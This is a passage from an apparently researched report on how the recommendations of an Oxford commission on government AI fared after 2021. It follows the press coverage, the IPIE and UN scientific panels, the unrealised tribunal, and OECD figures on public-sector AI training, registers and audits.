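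The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (12 October 2020) was better. The reporter quoted the poll's question, so readers could see that it was about AI in general, and contrasted Chinese respondents' optimism with reports that their government was using AI for repression. But the article quoted no outside expert and did not mention the low response rate in North America.

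The most detailed article, BigDATAwire's *Oxford Researchers Propose Framework for Governmental AI Projects* (7 May 2021), was about smart cities. It explained how Ramizo had sorted government projects by the importance of the problem and the resources available. A "reformer" project, such as South Korea's plan for a smart city on reclaimed land, has plenty of resources and tackles a central problem. A "steward" project, such as Hong Kong's regularly updated data on urban mobility, is well resourced but less critical. An "aspirant" project, such as New Clark in the Philippines, is ambitious but short of resources. An "adventurer" project has few resources and a minor aim, so it carries the least risk.

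BigDATAwire also reported the advice that governments should first ask whether they need AI at all. A project in Jakarta, for example, had modelled the impact of floods by analysing Twitter posts without AI. Other advice was to keep a working alternative in case the AI fails, buy in bulk where possible, and require products that work with other suppliers' systems. The article illustrated the need for in-house experts with Malaysia, which had adopted policies to increase its number of data scientists from 100 in 2014 to 14,000 in 2020.

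Ramizo's closing quotation in the BigDATAwire article also appears in the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Oxford researchers propose new framework for AI governance*. According to both, the study was based on 103 written sources and interviews with three officials. The classification may help officials think about a project, but three interviews are too few to show that it can predict which projects will fail, and BigDATAwire did not raise this question.

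Irish Tech News covered the standards paper in a short item in the style of a press release, *New Oxford report sets out recommendations for EU AI regulation*, which listed the recommendations without comment. The item is undated, but McFadden and colleagues' firm noted the coverage on 9 December 2021.

Coverage in Global Government Forum, The Next Web, BigDATAwire and Irish Tech News included no criticism of the commission's work. This is common in brief reports of new research and does not mean that specialists agreed with the work. Still, the commission faced much less criticism in these outlets than Howard's project did over its research on bots and junk news.

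### Research and recommendations

A web search for the final report found only Oxford's own pages. That one search could easily have missed articles in print or in other languages, but it suggests that the final report attracted less attention than the survey did.

The report came out within days of the standards paper and shortly before Christmas, which cannot have helped its coverage. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release also described the proposed scientific panel and tribunal as "new independent standards bodies", a dull and rather inaccurate label for the commission's boldest idea. A journalist who read on would have found a proposal for a global court for disputes about government AI, but no country had offered to host it and no company had agreed to appear before it. The survey was easier to write a headline about because it ranked regions.

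On this evidence, the commissioned research was cited and reported more widely than the recommendations. The articles on the survey and smart cities appeared months before the commission published its proposals for a panel and a tribunal, so they could not have reported them. The scholars who cited the standards paper were interested in European law, and could use a fact from it whether or not they wanted a new international body. The paper was also about a law that the EU later passed, so people had a reason to read it years after the commission closed.

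## What became of its recommendations after 2022?

The commission seems to have stopped work when it published what it called its "concluding report" in December 2021. A web search found nothing the commissioners did together in 2022. In August 2026 its website still carried the promise that the group "will bring forward" recommendations. After 2021 the proposals therefore depended on what individual commissioners did next, and on governments that might have had the same ideas anyway.

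The recommendation for a scientific panel fared best. Two organisations, one that Howard helped found and one that the UN General Assembly created, now do part of the work the commissioners intended for it.

### A panel in Zurich

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) is a non-governmental organisation that reviews research on misinformation, algorithmic bias and online manipulation. It has about ten staff in Zurich and a network of more than 500 researchers.

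The panel's founders first proposed it in spring 2021, while the commission was still sitting. PeaceTech Lab, an American organisation that uses technology to prevent violence, held a session at the first Nobel Prize Summit to call for an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Information Environment", modelled on the IPCC. According to PeaceTech Lab (2021), Howard told the session that engineering "always has political consequences" and that the new panel might be the place to start discussing what an algorithmic audit would look like. The commissioners later gave their own scientific body the same task.

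In October 2021, Sheldon Himelfarb, the head of PeaceTech Lab, and Howard argued in a CNN article, *What's stunning about the misinformation trend*, that experts should review the evidence and build an international consensus, with governments' backing (Himelfarb and Howard, 2021). They complained that researchers working alone got only limited snapshots of data and that platforms often shut them out.

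In 2022 the Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science, gave Howard's Oxford college a grant to form the panel. The foundation's entry for the grant, *Balliol College in the University of Oxford*, describes the panel as "international" and "independent", but does not call it intergovernmental, as the previous year's plan had. Thirty scientists met in Oxford that September to work out the panel's mission, structure and method for reaching consensus. Howard and Himelfarb launched it at the next Nobel Prize Summit, in Washington in May 2023.

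The IPIE's first scientific panel dealt with AI audits. Wendy Chun, a professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada, led its nine months of deliberation, which produced a Global Framework for AI Audits. The IPIE announced the framework in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the framework, auditors should be independent and well qualified, have full access to a system's model, data and documentation, and publish what they find. They should also look at effects in poorer countries and along the whole supply chain, including the mining of rare earths.

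Government agencies are among the framework's intended users. If a city suspected that its fraud-scoring software was treating people with irregular hours unfairly, this kind of audit would let an outsider examine both the supplier's model and the city's records, and claimants could read the result. But the framework is only advice, so a city that wants this access has to write it into the contract before it buys the software.

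The audit framework is the closest the IPIE has come to the commission's subject. The IPIE's other panels, none of which is about how public bodies buy and run AI, have covered topics including climate science, child protection on social media, peacebuilding and economic inclusion.

### The commission's part in the IPIE

Three of the ten commissioners have held leading positions at the IPIE. Philip Howard is its president, and Howard Rosen, the solicitor, is a trustee. Julian King has also been a trustee, although the IPIE's *Board of Trustees* page in December 2024 listed Rosen but not him. A fourth commissioner, Safiya Noble, took part in a discussion at the launch.

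The commission and the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) had many people in common but wrote surprisingly little about each other. The commission does not appear in PeaceTech Lab's account of the 2021 session, in Himelfarb and Howard's article or in the Oxford Martin School's launch announcement, *International Panel on the Information Environment launches at 2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023), which traces the idea for the panel to the 2021 summit. The IPIE's biography of Howard, *Philip Howard*, credits him with "chairing policy commissions" but does not name any. One web search found no IPIE paper that mentions the commission, though it could easily have missed a one-line acknowledgement in a founding document. The commission's final report does not mention the IPIE, even though Howard had called for it on CNN's website two months earlier.

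The December 2021 report cannot have inspired the proposal, which Howard had publicly supported more than seven months earlier. The commissioners' private discussions, which began in 2020, could have influenced him, but he could just as easily have brought the idea to the commission from the Nobel session.

The most likely explanation is that Howard applied the IPCC model to two subjects at about the same time. He later gave an Oxford talk, advertised on OxTalks, that began with public attitudes to AI, the subject of the commission's most widely reported paper. He went on to present the IPIE as a way to produce better evidence and raise public confidence, which were also the commission's aims. The commission's own contribution may have been colleagues, since King and Rosen had worked with Howard for well over a year before they joined his new board.

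### A panel at the United Nations

The idea of an "IPCC for AI" is older than the commission. In December 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. The panel became the Global Partnership on AI, which began work in June 2020, a month before the commission did. By 2024 the UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak and OpenAI's Sam Altman had all called for new international AI bodies modelled on existing ones.

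The UN's own panel came out of a process that also began in 2020, when Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI. He set up the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a permanent scientific panel and a global forum where governments could discuss the panel's findings. Governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024.

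In 2021, the commissioners had named this summit as a possible launch venue. They chose well, but a planned meeting of world leaders was an obvious choice, so their prediction does not show that anyone at the summit had read their report. The official history of the panel in the United Nations' *FAQ* includes the advisory body and the compact but not the commission.

One commissioner, Wendy Hall, was also a member of the advisory body. She could have raised the commission's ideas there, but members served as individuals and the final report represented a majority consensus, so her membership alone is weak evidence of influence. Another member of that body, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, also worked on the IPIE's audit framework. International panels on a new subject tend to draw on some of the same experts, as these two projects did.

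The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. Guterres recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members then elected two chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

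The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to make good rules but may get it too late to act on. The panel can publish shorter briefs between its annual reports, the next of which is due in May 2027.

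| | Commission's proposal | IPIE | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public-service AI | The information environment | All non-military AI |
| Role of governments | Joint founders and members | No part in running it | Created it and appoint its experts |
| Main work | Review evidence and evaluate members' policies | Assess research topic by topic | Annual report and occasional briefs |

The UN panel's remit is far wider than the one the commissioners proposed. Its preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. It also covers health and education, and governments run many hospitals and schools, but none of the seven areas is public administration. An official's questions about whether fraud-scoring software works, or how to write a contract for it, might be answered only under the heading "management, governance & reliability",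 if at all.

### How close should governments be?

Howard's views on government involvement seem to have shifted. In 2021 he and Himelfarb wanted government backing for their panel and praised the IPCC for the legitimacy it gets from its 195 member countries. The scientists who later set up the IPIE decided that a committee of states could not credibly run it, and they also wanted no direct ties to industry.

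Governments argued over the same question when they negotiated the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented one side in the talks, a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the dispute in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He wrote that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

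The argument for involving governments is that they are more likely to act on findings they asked for. At the IPCC, they help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, which makes it hard for them to disown the results later. Their involvement also slows the work. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which is a very long time in AI, and Oweke noted that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

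The UN panel is a compromise in which governments choose the members, but neither they nor UN officials approve the findings. Oweke reported that governments also wanted to protect the panel from UN agencies' competition for mandates and money. He reported that they were unwilling to put its support staff under the UN's digital technology office alone. That office ended up coordinating the staff, with people from two other agencies. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

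The IPIE can publish whatever its scientists conclude, and no government can delay its reports. But governments don't have to read them, and the organisation has to keep raising money. For example, it has a $750,000 grant from the Knight Foundation for work on digital literacy and other projects. The UN panel, by contrast, has a guaranteed audience because it presents its report each year to a meeting open to all member states.

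The UN's arrangement looks like a sensible compromise for most questions about AI, but it suits the commission's subject less well. When the question is whether governments are using AI badly, the governments under examination also appoint the experts. The commissioners wanted their panel to evaluate member states' policies, whereas the United Nations has ruled out prescribing policy. An independent organisation like the IPIE would be freer to criticise a ministry's software, but it has put most of its effort into other subjects.

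### The tribunal and the feasibility study

Of the two bodies the commissioners proposed, the IPIE and the UN panel are something like successors only to the scientific one. Neither organisation settles disputes. The IPIE assesses research. The UN panel does not set or enforce rules, and the annual meeting that receives its reports has no enforcement powers.

Two web searches found no evidence that anyone carried out the feasibility study, though a private study might exist. The IPIE's founders settled many of the same questions about a scientific body before its launch, including its country, legal form, leaders and way of working. But their panel was on the information environment, so we can infer little from their choices about what a panel on public services would have cost.

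The tribunal was always going to be harder to start than the scientific panel, because it can't hear its first case until a government and a company have both agreed to be bound by it, and neither has much reason to agree while it has no record. A panel can begin with a grant and some willing professors and earn its reputation later. The commissioners hoped that both governments and companies would value quick and consistent rulings. That might persuade a supplier that sells to 30 governments, but it is less likely to persuade a ministry that expects to win in its own courts.

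People affected by governments' use of AI still have few places to complain. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, found in a survey that only 8 of 36 governments had a way for citizens to give feedback or make complaints about it. A complaints desk is much less ambitious than a global tribunal, but it would be more useful to someone whose housing benefit had stopped.

### Training and procurement

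The commission's advice to national governments looks much more successful, at least on paper. The figures below, from the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), cover 2023 and 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States, which did not take part.

| Measure | Countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Any training to support AI in government | 32 |
| Training on using AI in public services | 13 |
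| Central help with buying AI | 21 |
| Compulsory risk assessment before launch | 14 |
| Audits after launch | 11 |
| Transparency law or standard | 11 |
| Public register of algorithms | 6 |
| Any study of the impact of AI projects | 10 |

Almost every government trains its staff in some way, but much of the training is general. The most common courses teach how to use AI tools (28 countries) and ethics (22). The commissioners wanted officials who could take part in designing, buying and overseeing a system, and a short course on writing prompts will not prepare them for that. The shortage of help with procurement is more serious. The OECD warned that governments without such help risk becoming dependent on one supplier and signing contracts that leave out auditing and data rights. Ramizo and Vogl, writing for the commission in 2021, had described much the same danger.

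The commissioners also asked each government to keep a central store of knowledge about its AI projects. Thirteen countries now have a central list of projects, though only Australia, Canada and Estonia require agencies to contribute. Estonia's covers almost 170 uses of AI at nearly 60 institutions. Such a list would let one department see what another had already tried, which is most of what the commissioners wanted.

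The commission should not be credited with the growth in training. Some of the training predates the commission. Officials in Czechia, Luxembourg and Norway can take Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki launched in 2018. Much of the rest is very recent, including an 80-hour diploma for public servants in Colombia and a British programme called "AI for All". The OECD linked the recent surge of interest in AI to rapid advances in generative AI. Once staff could open a chatbot in a browser, governments could see the need for training without a commission's advice.

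### Disclosure and certification

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the closest match to the commission's advice on disclosure. Public bodies use it to publish who is responsible for an algorithm, what it does, its risks and how they are managing them. But the government released the first version on 29 November 2021, two weeks before the commission's final report, so that report cannot have prompted it. The commission had also called for more openness in earlier papers, which came out in time to influence the standard, although the dates alone don't prove that they did.

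The British register held 131 records when the OECD described it, compared with more than 1,300 in the Dutch register. The two countries may count different things and include different public bodies, so these totals are not a reliable comparison of how many algorithms their officials use. Still, 131 is a small number for a government the size of Britain's, and citizens can't tell from the register what has been left out.

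Progress elsewhere has been slow. The share of OECD countries with either a transparency standard or a register rose from 7 of 33 in 2023 to 11 of 36 in 2025. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but the European Commission had proposed this in April 2021, eight months before the Oxford commissioners reported. Most of the Act's provisions did not yet apply in early 2026. The commissioners had hoped that their scientific body would combine national lists into an international database, but the UN panel's mandate does not include this.

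Certification has progressed less. Only 11 of the 36 governments audit their AI systems after launch, and most national oversight bodies mainly write guidance. Türkiye has started a national certification programme for risk management. Hennessy and Mügge noted that the EU's harmonised standards for high-risk systems still lacked detail in June 2026.

The IPIE's framework might help here, since a certifier needs an agreed definition of a good audit before it can certify anything. The framework sets out how auditors should work and what they should be able to see. Someone would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable in a system that stops people's benefits, and have the power to withdraw a certificate when the software exceeds it.
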